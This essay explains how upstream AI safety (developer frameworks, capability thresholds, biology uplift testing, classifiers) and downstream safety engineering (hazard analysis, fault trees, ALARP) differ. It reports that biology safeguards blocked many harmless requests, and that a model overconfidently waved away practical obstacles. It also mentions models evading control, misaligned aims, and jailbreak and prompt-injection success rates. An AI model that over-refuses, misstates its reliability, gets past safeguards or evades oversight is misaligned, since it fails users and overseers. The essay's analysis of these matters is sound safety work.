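# Joining Upstream and Downstream Safety for Frontier AI

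## What are upstream and downstream AI safety?

Upstream and downstream safety are two approaches to artificial intelligence (AI) safety. Upstream safety is the work a developer does to assess and limit what a general-purpose AI model could do, whatever anyone later uses it for. Downstream safety is the work of assessing whether a particular system is safe enough to do a particular job in a particular place. The names come from *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025), by McDermid, Jia and Habli of the University of York.

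*Joining Upstream and Downstream Safety for Frontier AI* illustrates the difference with a robot that poses different risks, and needs different controls, in a care home and in a factory. Care home residents may be frail or confused, and some will grab the robot's arm to steady themselves. A fence can't separate them from the robot because it has to work close to them, so the controls have to be things like low force, low speed and staff within call. Factory workers are trained, and a fence or a light beam that cuts the power can keep them out of reach, but the loads are heavier and the robot moves faster. An engineer who had approved the robot for one building would have to redo much of the work for the other.

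Something close to this is happening to Atlas, a humanoid robot from the American company Boston Dynamics. The Korea Daily's *Atlas Humanoid Robot* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Atlas was training at a Hyundai site in Georgia, lifting wheels and carrying parts around a mock-up of a car plant to prepare for the real production line. By mid-November, according to The Korea Daily's *Boston Dynamics Atlas* (2026), it was on its way to a semiconductor factory for testing. Even if the Georgia trials show what happens when Atlas drops a wheel, they can't establish what it might knock over in a chip plant.

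### Where the two traditions come from

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on large amounts of data rather than from rules that programmers write. Large language models learn mostly from text, and the big ones are general-purpose, so the same model can draft a letter, debug code and answer questions about chemistry. Frontier models are among the most capable of their day. Their developers release them without knowing most of the ways customers will use them, so upstream work concentrates on dangers that do not depend on the use. McDermid and colleagues give as examples a model's ability to evade human control and its ability to produce harmful content, such as instructions for making bombs. Their downstream example is a self-driving vehicle, which engineers assess for its "operational design domain", the road layouts, speed limits, weather and other conditions it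 has to cope with.

Downstream safety is much older than upstream safety. McDermid and colleagues date the engineering tradition behind it from about 1950, and that tradition assumes that a system has a known purpose. For example, under the international safety standard IEC 61508, a safe system "functions correctly or fails in a predictable manner", as cited by Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) in *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*. Applying that test requires knowing what correct functioning is, and for a general-purpose model there is no single answer. Gao and colleagues describe another difficulty, which also affects narrower AI. Engineers check conventional software against its safety requirements with comprehensive tests, but an AI system in the open world meets inputs that nobody could have listed beforehand, and its behaviour can drift as the data it receives change.

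Upstream safety took its present shape at two government summits. At Bletchley Park in England, in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a report from April 2024 that three of the four had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute the access they had agreed to. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from the United States, China, the Middle East and Europe signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and more organisations had signed by February 2025. The UK government announced that leading developers without a published safety framework would publish one before a further summit in France. A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules for testing its models for severe risks and deciding what safeguards they need. These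 rules usually set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger protection. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) counts four companies that had a framework by October 2024: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic.

The two traditions use the word "safety" somewhat differently. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli argue that the word has widened since safety science fixed its older meaning, and that people now apply it both to less severe harms and to kinds of harm that safety science did not cover. Habli is also one of the three people who introduced the upstream and downstream pairing. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on a general-purpose model, includes the tone of the model's refusals in its safety evaluation results, which a railway engineer would be unlikely to consider a safety matter.

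### From the model to the workplace

There are usually at least two other organisations between a model's developer and the people the model affects. A system builder turns the model into a product, and a deployer uses the product in its own work. Boston Dynamics' inspection service is an example. The company's four-legged robot, Spot, photographs industrial sites, and its Orbit software interprets the pictures, as Automation World explains. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 model, which can read gauges and other instruments, does much of the interpreting. So Google DeepMind is the model developer, Boston Dynamics is the system builder, and the deployers are the factories and plants that use Spot to look for spills, worn conveyor belts or abnormal pressure readings. Boston Dynamics switched all customers enrolled in the service to the Gemini-powered version on 8 April 2026.

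Suppliers can keep changing an AI product after they sell it. Boston Dynamics updates its models in the cloud and promotes this as sparing customers installation and scheduled downtime. Further up the supply chain, Google retired version 1.6 of Gemini Robotics ER on 31 August 2026, according to the *Gemini Robotics ER* documentation, which asks developers to switch to ER 2 by changing the model's name in their code. A deployer that found a tool acceptable in April may therefore have a different tool by the autumn, without having done anything.

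Each organisation along the chain also sees a different part of the risk. Google DeepMind built ER 2 on Gemini 3.5 Flash, and its assessment of severe risks from Gemini 3.5 Flash did not cover robots or workplaces. The company judged that the model was unlikely to reach any of its capability thresholds, because a related model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had reached none and Gemini 3.5 Flash added nothing material in the relevant areas. Earlier models in the series had come close enough to the threshold for cyber attacks to set off an alert, so the company ran extra tests there, and Gemini 3.5 Flash stayed below the threshold. This assessment is useful for understanding Gemini 3.5 Flash, but a plant manager could not use it to judge whether a robot might walk into somebody.

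The developer did go further for the robotics model. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that the model halts a humanoid robot when a person is nearby and lets it resume once the area is clear. But Google DeepMind warns on its general robot safety page, *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, that this kind of stop "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system", and adds that it has not tested its models on every make of robot. Google's developer documentation makes developers responsible for a safe environment around the robot. The terms in Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) bar the model from safety-critical work, with healthcare as the first example. That ban would very probably cover the York authors' care home, and would cover a factory if a malfunction there could foreseeably injure someone.

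The roles do not always belong to separate firms. Hyundai now owns Boston Dynamics outright, according to Carscoops' *Hyundai Now Fully Owns The Robot Maker* (2026), and plans to use 25,000 Atlas robots at its own sites, so Atlas's system builder and deployer belong to one group. That should make it easier for robot experts and factory experts to talk to each other. Boston Dynamics (2026) also announced a joint research programme with Google DeepMind in January to bring Gemini models to Atlas. Hyundai therefore has access to both the system builder and the model developer, which most buyers of an AI product lack.

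### How builders adapt a model, and the three routes to an application

Three common ways for system builders to change what a model does are fine-tuning, retrieval and turning it into an agent. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on examples of the task, which alters the model itself. Retrieval leaves the model unchanged and gives it documents to draw on when it answers, such as a plant's maintenance manuals. An agent is a model that can use tools and choose its own steps towards a goal. For example, when a robot running Gemini Robotics ER is told to put an apple in a bowl, it breaks the task into locating, grasping and placing the apple, and calls the robot's functions to carry out those steps. These changes can be made quickly. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) reports that a related Google DeepMind model can adapt to a new two-armed robot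 in a few hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples.

McDermid and colleagues distinguish three routes by which AI reaches an application:

- Somebody derives a special-purpose system from a general model. The York authors' case is a language model that a builder fine-tunes to work out voyage plans for autonomous ships. The Spot inspection service belongs here as well.
- Engineers build the system with other AI and no frontier model comes into it. An image classifier that they train from scratch to spot pedestrians would be one instance.
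- People use a general model directly, as when a nurse types a question about a dose into a chatbot.

Upstream and downstream safety overlap most in systems like the voyage planner. The pedestrian classifier has a context of use but no frontier developer, so its safety engineers face a familiar kind of problem, largely without upstream help. The chatbot's developer has a safety framework, but nobody designed the chatbot to answer questions about doses, and quite possibly nobody has analysed what could go wrong when a nurse relies on it for that. The voyage planner gets both kinds of safety work. It inherits the general model's abilities and faults, along with any safeguards that survive fine-tuning, and an engineer can study the ship, crew and stretch of sea involved.

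That makes each side's knowledge valuable to the other. Language models sometimes state false things fluently, a fault called hallucination, which Google lists among the limitations of its robotics models. The developer may know how often this happens and under what conditions, but only someone who understands navigation can tell whether a particular error would send a ship on a harmless detour or across a sandbank.

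### Two misleading terms

The "deployment" safeguards or mitigations in developers' safety frameworks are upstream safeguards, although the name suggests something a hospital or a shipping company would do. In Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the term covers measures such as safety fine-tuning, which trains the model to behave safely, and monitoring for misuse. These measures are upstream because the developer designs them and applies them to its own model, to counter the misuse of dangerous capabilities or their use by a model with aims of its own. A rule that a nurse must confirm every dose the software suggests is a downstream safeguard, because it makes sense only for that use.

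The line between upstream and downstream safety is not quite as clean as this suggests, because upstream work also considers the products that others may build. Google's framework provides for testing a model with extra tools and computing power to estimate what systems built with it could do. But the scenarios that guide those tests are threats such as a cyber attack or the making of a biological weapon, not the use of a product in a hospital ward or a loading bay.

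The term "downstream developer" can also mislead, because it describes someone's position in the supply chain, not their method. Gao and colleagues use it for people who build software on models that others have trained. They interviewed 16 of these developers, surveyed 86 practitioners and compared the concerns they heard with 874 entries in a public database of AI incidents. Participants were generally well aware of safety problems, but their practices were unsystematic, varied widely and were often inadequate at the early stages, when a team prepares a project and picks its model. They mainly blamed a lack of concrete guidance. A downstream developer may therefore practise very little downstream safety, in the sense of methodically assessing a system in its context of use.

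### How the two compare

McDermid and colleagues compare upstream and downstream safety by what each starts from and how it then finds and controls risks.

| | Upstream safety | Downstream safety |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of the analysis | What the model can do, across all possible applications | What a particular system does in its context of use |
| Finding risks | Evaluations: structured tests for dangerous abilities and behaviour | Hazard analysis: a methodical search for what could go wrong in this use and whom it could harm |
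| Controlling risks | Safeguards on the model and on access to it, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests | Safeguards in the design and operation of the system, such as speed limits, barriers and human checks |

The paper's subtitle asks whether upstream and downstream safety are "both on the same river", and the answer is that upstream safety is a tributary. It feeds downstream safety because a safety engineer analysing a product can use what the developer has learned about the model's abilities and limits. It also has concerns of its own. A care home can do everything right with its robot and still have no influence over a stranger elsewhere who asks the same underlying model for help with a bomb, and it can't do much about a model that evades its developer's control. Those risks have to be dealt with at the level of the model.

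Some writers would join the two fields more closely by treating AI safety as a branch of safety engineering. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), a philosophical paper, finds this view too narrow because it would exclude projects that belong to AI safety if the field includes all work to prevent harm from AI. The York position avoids this problem because its comparison of upstream safety to a tributary allows for work outside safety engineering.

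The image also fits less well because water flows only one way, while McDermid and colleagues propose to carry ideas back upstream. One of these ideas is common mode failure, a long-standing concern of safety engineers, in which several safeguards that look independent all fail in the same way at the same time. They suggest using it to judge how strong the protections around a frontier model really are.

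## How does a frontier developer decide that a model is safe enough to release?

A frontier developer judges its own model under its own safety framework. It identifies the kinds of harm it considers most severe, works out how a model could cause each one, and sets capability thresholds. It then tests the model, adds safeguards, judges how much risk remains, and decides whether to release. After release, it monitors for misuse. Several of these steps use numbers, but the developer's conclusion that a model is safe enough is a judgement.

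*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from the AI-testing non-profit METR, lists twelve developers with a published safety framework, up from four in October 2024. Some laws now require such frameworks, and developers revise them often. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. OpenAI's dates from April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) said in May that it was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its framework in April 2026.

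The York paper describes the 2024 versions of these policies, and Anthropic's has since changed a good deal. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, the company originally promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with two lists: what it plans to do regardless of its rivals, and what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it does not commit to doing alone. Its reason, given in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

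### Choosing the risks and setting the thresholds

OpenAI has the most explicit rule for choosing which risks to track. The Decoder reports that the harm from a capability must be all of plausible, measurable, severe, new and irreversible. Three areas currently qualify under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025): biological and chemical weapons, cyber attacks, and AI that improves itself. A chatbot's mistakes on tax returns would not qualify, however many people they misled.

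Anthropic has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that could commit sabotage in positions of trust, and one concerns AI that automates research. Each is based on a threat model, a description of who would cause the harm and how. In the first weapons threat model, someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, makes a known weapon. In the second, a team develops a new weapon that could do at least as much damage as Covid-19. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs, whose main obstacle is recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

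The thresholds follow from these two stories. A model reaches the lower one, which Anthropic calls CB-1, if it can significantly help the person with the basic background. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can substitute for the specialist.

Anthropic reworded the higher threshold in May 2026, saying that the revision tracked the threat more closely (Anthropic, 2026). The commentator Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, objected that the old wording covered any significant help to people developing new weapons, while the new wording covers only the replacement of rare experts and so assumes that attackers lack nothing else. The new threshold is harder to reach. Anthropic placed one of its later models, Mythos 5, below it despite believing that the model could give well-resourced attackers significant help if it had no safeguards.

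### Testing for the lower biology threshold

Anthropic sells its most powerful model under two names. Fable is for everyone and has extra safeguards, while Mythos is for vetted customers and has looser ones. Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September 2026, is a separate, cheaper model.

The case for treating Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold relies heavily on comparison with Mythos 5.1, which was released three weeks earlier. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the two models differed only modestly across the company's biological and chemical tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 gives that model's results on three automated tests of its ability to help with known weapons.

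| What the model had to do | Result Anthropic would consider notable | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plan how to acquire a dangerous virus, in two long tasks | Above 0.80 on each | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Answer multiple-choice virology questions that include images | 0.221, the average for human experts | 0.58 |
| Design DNA fragments that assemble into a virus and get past DNA suppliers' screening | All 5 criteria for all 10 viruses, by at least one method | All 5 criteria for 1 virus |

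The third result is less reassuring than it looks. Anthropic plans to drop that test because it doubts that the scores show whether a design would work in a laboratory. A design can pass even if it would not produce a working virus, and fail even if it might.

Even the high scores do not prove that a science graduate could make a weapon with the model's help. Anthropic concluded only that Mythos 5.1 "may" cross the lower threshold, said that full confidence was hard to reach, and treated the model as if it had crossed. It took the same precaution with Opus 5.5. OpenAI reasoned similarly about cyber attacks in August 2026. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, then an upcoming model, had reached "critical" capability, the higher of its two levels. Under both frameworks, then, a model may need more protection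 if its developer cannot show that it is harmless.

### Testing for the higher one

Anthropic relies more on people to judge whether a model can replace a world-leading specialist, because this is harder to test automatically. For Mythos 5.1, it asked experts in biology, chemistry and weapons defence to work out catastrophic scenarios using a version of the model with its refusal training removed. They rated the model's help from 0 (no better than a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, a third gave it 0, and none of the experts gave it a 4.

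A second exercise addressed the same question with a harmless task. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with someone skilled in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops against an imaginary engineered fungus. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Their teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best team without a specialist beat one of the specialists' teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. Frontier Design Group, which ran the exercise with Anthropic, concluded that the non-specialists had largely closed the gap in expertise, and Anthropic agreed.

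Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the threshold, despite this apparent evidence that it had. It decided this because the model rarely produced new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement, was overconfident and made mistakes that took expertise to catch. In the crop exercise, for instance, specialists spotted a conflict between resistance genes that the model had not flagged. Opus 5.5 had several of the same weaknesses, so Anthropic judged it to be below the higher threshold too.

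Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November 2026. Its system card, quoted at length in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), describes a larger exercise with one scenario about viruses that infect bacteria and another about rare earths. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Thirteen of 16 participants in the first scenario and 14 of 16 in the second said they could not have finished in the 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. But no team's report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and a team of specialists in bacterial viruses wrote the highest-rated one. Anthropic found that the model still cited papers only superficially related to the problem and mistook small variations on existing work for new ideas. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold.

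Mowshowitz agreed with that decision but asked what number would have changed it. Anthropic has not set one. It argues in its policy that AI is developing too fast to specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. The problem is real, but leaving the number open makes the decision hard for an outsider to check, and a company could go on finding weaknesses in one model after another. In an independent review of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR pointed out that the higher-threshold decision depends heavily on tests that people have to run. These tests are slow and small, and one sceptical chemist can visibly change the results.

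### Adding safeguards and judging the remaining risk

Once Anthropic treats a model as having reached the lower threshold, it applies several protections. Classifiers, separate programs that screen conversations as they happen, block dangerous requests and answers. Vetted researchers can get exemptions. The company pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, which are tricks that get around the safeguards, and keeps a plan for responding quickly when one is found. It also guards the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief could run a stolen copy without any of the other protections.

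Anthropic went further with Opus 5.5, giving it the expanded biological safeguards it had already put on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, which also restrict research that could serve either medicine or weapons. This is close to the company's plan for the higher threshold, CB-2, which is to extend protections of the same strength to a wider set of uses. The decision on CB-2 therefore made less difference to the safeguards than one might expect. Crossing the threshold would still have committed Anthropic to identifying the most worrying routes to a new weapon and briefing policymakers on how to detect them.

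Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 only to organisations it had approved. Everyone else got Fable 5.2, which *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes as having strong biology safeguards.

These safeguards also interfere with legitimate work. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks on Fable 5 by about 85 percent because too many harmless requests were triggering them. The company continued to block fields such as virology and toxicology. To test how well the classifiers resist attack, it built an automated system for finding jailbreaks and compared the results with what paid outsiders had found between April and September. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the system met the company's goal of at least matching all those outsiders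 combined.

The developer then has to judge how much risk is left. Anthropic described the risk of catastrophe from known weapons made with Mythos 5.1 as "low, but still not negligible" with the safeguards in place. Google DeepMind (2025) says it makes "explicit determinations of risk acceptability" at this stage. OpenAI requires that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" severe risks. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes OpenAI for not saying how sure it must be that its safeguards work, which leaves "sufficiently" open to wide interpretation.

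### The decision and what follows it

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate and what to release. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The board and the trust have to approve the assessment only when the company relies heavily on the argument that its model adds little to the danger from other developers' models. OpenAI bases approval on a report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the latest changes at Google DeepMind but finds that the company still relies on internal judgement, with little outside accountability.

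Outsiders take part in the testing. METR (2026) examined Mythos 5.2 before release, without payment, and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. METR drafted its summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. The examination covered the research threshold, not biology. Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review of a risk report only when the trust asks for one, or when the report both covers a model that has crossed the research threshold and leaves out information a safety researcher would need.

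After release, the developer keeps looking for misuse. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported weapons development. Every three to six months, the company also publishes a report on the risks of all its released models, which it can use to revise earlier judgements.

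A company can also pause releases for reasons that no threshold covers. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November 2026, three weeks after Fable 5.2 came out, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up. Anthropic's policy allows it to do this at any time.

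### Measured against ordinary risk management

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published by Stelling, Murray and colleagues in December 2025, scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The four groups of criteria cover how a company identifies risks, how it analyses and evaluates them, how it treats them and how it governs the whole process. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 percent. Almost all the companies failed to quantify the risk they would tolerate, to say what level of capability would make them pause development, or to search systematically for risks they had not thought of.

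These scores are for the 2025 frameworks. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since revised theirs, while OpenAI's main framework has not changed. Anthropic's revision added regular risk reports, which should help its score. But it also weakened the promise to pause and did not add a numerical limit on risk.

In October 2025, an Oxford-led group also compared safety frameworks with international risk-management standards. The most general of these standards, ISO 31000, has much the same steps as a safety framework: identify, analyse, evaluate and treat risks, and keep monitoring them. But under ISO 31000 an organisation also decides early how much risk it is willing to take, and compares each risk with that limit. Capability thresholds, by contrast, describe what a model can do. A model that could help to make a weapon might pose a large or small risk, depending on who can use it and how well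 the safeguards hold.

### What the procedure catches and what it misses

The procedure is good at finding rare and terrible harms that no customer would look for. A hospital that buys a model to summarise patients' notes has no reason to test whether it can help someone make viruses. The hospital also couldn't test this properly, because it has no access to a version without safeguards and probably no weapons experts. The developer has that version and can hire the experts. It can also act on the results for every user at once.

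It is much weaker at saying how likely a catastrophe is. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it promised reports that would "quantify risk", but the main claims in its August *Risk Report* (2026) use words such as "unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely". The report also raised the estimated risk of catastrophe from a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, from "very low" to "low". A reader can tell that Anthropic had become more worried but not by how much. The likelihood is hard to estimate because there is no record of AI-assisted pandemics from which to work out a rate. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), also points out in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that no choice of safeguards can bring the risk to zero. A developer could still give a rough range and say how unsure it is.

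The procedure also leaves out most contexts of use and the ordinary errors that matter in them. Anthropic says it wants to keep its policy focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and it deals with other harms through its rules for users and separate research. It measures false statements and performance on health questions and publishes the results in the same system cards, but a bad score would not cross any of its four thresholds.

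The biology tests show how much the two kinds of safety can differ. Reviewers of Mythos 5.1 found that it made scaling errors of a factor of ten or more, gave dose figures that were guesses, and assured users that practical obstacles were not a problem until challenged. Users who knew enough to challenge it tended to catch the errors, and the others carried them forward. The reviewers mostly used a version without safeguards, which may have made some of these faults worse. Anthropic took such faults as a reason to believe that the model could not replace a weapons expert and was therefore safer to release. A nurse asking the same model about a dose would have good reason to think they made it less safe.

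## How do safety engineers decide that a system is safe enough to use?

Safety engineers judge whether a system is safe for a particular use. They define the system and its setting, identify the hazards, look for the causes of each, estimate the risk and choose controls. Then they record what risk remains and who has accepted it. If a nurse wanted an AI model's help with a dose, the engineers would first ask which drugs the ward uses, how ill the patients are, who checks the model's answer and what machine delivers the drug.

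Suppose a hospital wants a language model to suggest doses, which a nurse confirms and a syringe pump delivers. The system to analyse then includes the model, the pump, the software that passes patients' records to the model, and the nurse, who may be looking after eight other people.

### Finding the hazards

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A syringe pump running at ten times the intended rate is a hazard. The risk depends on how often that happens and what is in the syringe, since morphine at that rate can stop a patient breathing, while salt water usually won't.

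To find hazards, people who know the system ask how each step of its intended operation could go wrong, often using a list of prompts such as "too much" or "not provided". They log each hazard with the action needed to control it, so a hazard they miss gets no controls. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), which covers a method of this kind for a breast-screening robot, warns that the results depend on how creatively the analysts use the prompts.

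### Finding the causes

Fault tree analysis starts from the hazard and works down to its causes. At each level, analysts ask which failures could produce the event above, and whether any one of them would be enough (an "OR" gate) or all of them must happen together (an "AND" gate). If the failures are independent, analysts multiply their probabilities at an AND gate. At an OR gate, they can add them as long as the failures are rare. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) identifies a 1975 American study of nuclear reactors as the first large-scale use of fault tree analysis to estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

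Failure modes and effects analysis works in the opposite direction. Analysts list the ways one component could fail and trace how each failure would affect the whole system. For the pump's upper dose limit, they might ask what happens if a technician forgets to load the limit for a new drug or enters it in the wrong units. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adapts the method to AI by listing the causes of each failure, the signals that would reveal it and the controls that would contain it. One of its examples is a change in the documents a model retrieves, which can directly affect the model's answers. In the hospital, somebody might upload a new drug list that gives doses in micrograms where the old one used milligrams.

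Engineers use both methods because each can miss dangers. They can use a fault tree to trace the causes of only those hazards they have already listed. Working up from the components can reveal unlisted hazards, but engineers usually consider failures one at a time when they do this, so they tend to miss dangerous combinations.

### A fault tree for an overdose

Here is a small fault tree for a patient receiving ten times the intended dose. All the figures are invented, including the 10 million orders a year, which fits a national health service better than a single hospital.

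| What has to go wrong | Invented probability | Overdoses still on course, per year |
|---|---|---|
| The AI suggests ten times the right dose | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| The human check misses it | 1 in 20 | 500 |
| The pump's upper limit fails to stop it | 1 in 1,000 | 0.5 |

All three have to happen, so an AND gate joins them. If they are independent, the probability of an overdose is 1/1,000 × 1/20 × 1/1,000, or 5 in 100 million orders, which works out to one overdose every two years.

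The tree also shows how much safety depends on the pump limit. Without it there would be 500 overdoses a year, and even a model that made a tenth as many errors would only reduce that to 50. A health service that bought a better model but let its pump limits go out of date would be worse off.

The multiplication is wrong if the failures are connected. For example, if the pump takes its limits from the same drug list as the AI, one mistake in the list makes both fail, which is called a common mode failure.

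The individual figures can also be wrong. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports real figures from a tool that 16 Kenyan primary care clinics used between July and September 2024. Doctors reviewed 1,469 records and found actively harmful advice from the model in 115 of them, and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the final notes. About 58 percent of the harmful advice therefore got past the clinician, compared with 5 percent in the invented tree. The Kenyan figure covers every kind of harmful advice, and confirming a pump order is a different task, so the figure may not apply here. If it did, the tree would give about six overdoses a year instead of one every two years.

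The same review found that in 118 cases the tool had fully removed a risk present in the clinician's own first notes, so it is not clear that switching it off would have made patients safer. A fault tree for harm caused by the AI does not include the harm it prevents.

### When nothing has broken

Engineers used to concentrate on failures and assume that a system working as intended was safe. McDermid and colleagues describe how autonomous machines, particularly cars, made engineers also examine the "safety of the intended function", meaning whether the system is safe when every part does its job. In the hospital, the model could suggest the standard adult dose, the nurse could confirm it, and the pump could deliver exactly that amount to a patient whose kidneys can't clear the drug. If nobody had designed the software to pass on kidney results, this could happen without any part failing.

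*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. When the user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting, the agent moves the meeting and emails colleagues the reason. The calendar and email tools work correctly, and no attacker is involved.

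McDermid and colleagues see the same concern in upstream safety, which focuses on capabilities. A model that helps somebody make a biological weapon has done what the user asked, and done it well, so it has not malfunctioned.

### Choosing the controls

The best control is to remove the hazard. For example, the hospital might stock only syringes too small to hold a tenfold overdose. Where that isn't possible, engineers make the harm less likely or less severe, and they try to design the system so that no single failure can cause it.

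Engineers use integrity levels to decide how much care each part of a system needs. The more a part has to reduce the risk, as determined by the risk assessment, the higher its level and the more rigorous its design and testing must be. The safety standard IEC 61508 has four levels. The pump limit in the example lets through only one in every thousand overdoses that reach it, so it would need much stronger evidence than an on-screen reminder to double-check. The limit is also simple enough to test thoroughly, which is a good reason to give this job to the pump rather than the language model.

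Feakins and colleagues see a possible parallel between integrity levels and the capability thresholds in developers' safety frameworks, since both require more protection as the danger rises. They suggest that equivalent industry standards would help, though they acknowledge long-standing reservations about integrity levels. The parallel is incomplete because an integrity level applies to a part with a known function, such as stopping an overdose, while a capability threshold applies to a model that may be used for thousands of tasks.

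### How much safety is enough

Under British law, an employer can stop adding controls when the risk is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The test comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal case about a coal mine. *ALARP "at a glance"*, published by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, explains that an employer must adopt a safety measure unless the money, time or trouble it takes is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. It gives two extreme examples, in which spending £1 million would be grossly disproportionate to save five employees from bruised knees, but obviously not to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people.

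HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a now-withdrawn guide for major chemical sites, divides risks into three bands. Operators must reduce an intolerable risk almost regardless of cost. For a broadly acceptable risk, following established good practice may be enough. For risks between these bands, the operator must answer two questions: "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?"

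The guide's figures show how demanding the second question can be. If every overdose in the worked example were fatal and another automatic check prevented half of them, the check would save one life every four years. At the guide's 2008 value of about £1.65 million for preventing a death, that is worth roughly £410,000 a year. An ordinary cost-benefit test would let the health service refuse to pay more than that, but ALARP would require it to pay unless the cost was grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The guide mentions a suggested upper limit of ten times the benefit, which would be about £4.1 million a year here.

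Usually nobody has to do this calculation, because HSE's inspectors compare what an employer does with recognised good practice. They reason from first principles when a situation is complex or a technology is too new for good practice to exist. An AI tool that suggests doses would probably need that second approach, at least in part.

Feakins and colleagues also recommend ALARP for frontier AI. They note that even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe seems to make the severity infinite, and they think ALARP eases this problem. It is hard to see how, because if the harm is infinite, no cost is grossly disproportionate to it, and the developer would have to keep spending until it ran out of money or stopped building the model. The test works better for harms that can be given a finite value.

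ALARP does not mean zero risk, and HSE accepts that harm will sometimes occur even where an employer has met the test. Somebody therefore has to either accept the remaining risk or put more resources into reducing it. Feakins and colleagues call this person or body the risk owner. In the hospital, it might be the medical director, who would accept a stated chance of an overdose on particular wards with particular pumps. The developers of safety-critical systems record what they have done about each remaining risk, and the record supports the safety case, the structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for its use.

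### One in a million and tens of percent

McDermid and colleagues observed in January 2025 that engineers may aim for at most one unsafe failure in a million operations or hours, or even fewer, while jailbreaks succeeded tens of percent of the time in tests of AI models. Models have since become harder to attack. The table below gives rates from 2026 for jailbreaks and for prompt injection, in which an attacker tries to override a model's instructions, often by hiding commands in something it reads. OpenAI published the figures for GPT-6 Astra. The others come from system cards, as reported in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

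| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Jailbreaks seeking forbidden help with cyber attacks | 8.5% (41% for GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct prompt injection by an automated attacker | About 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Commands hidden in material the model receives through its tools | 3.77% |
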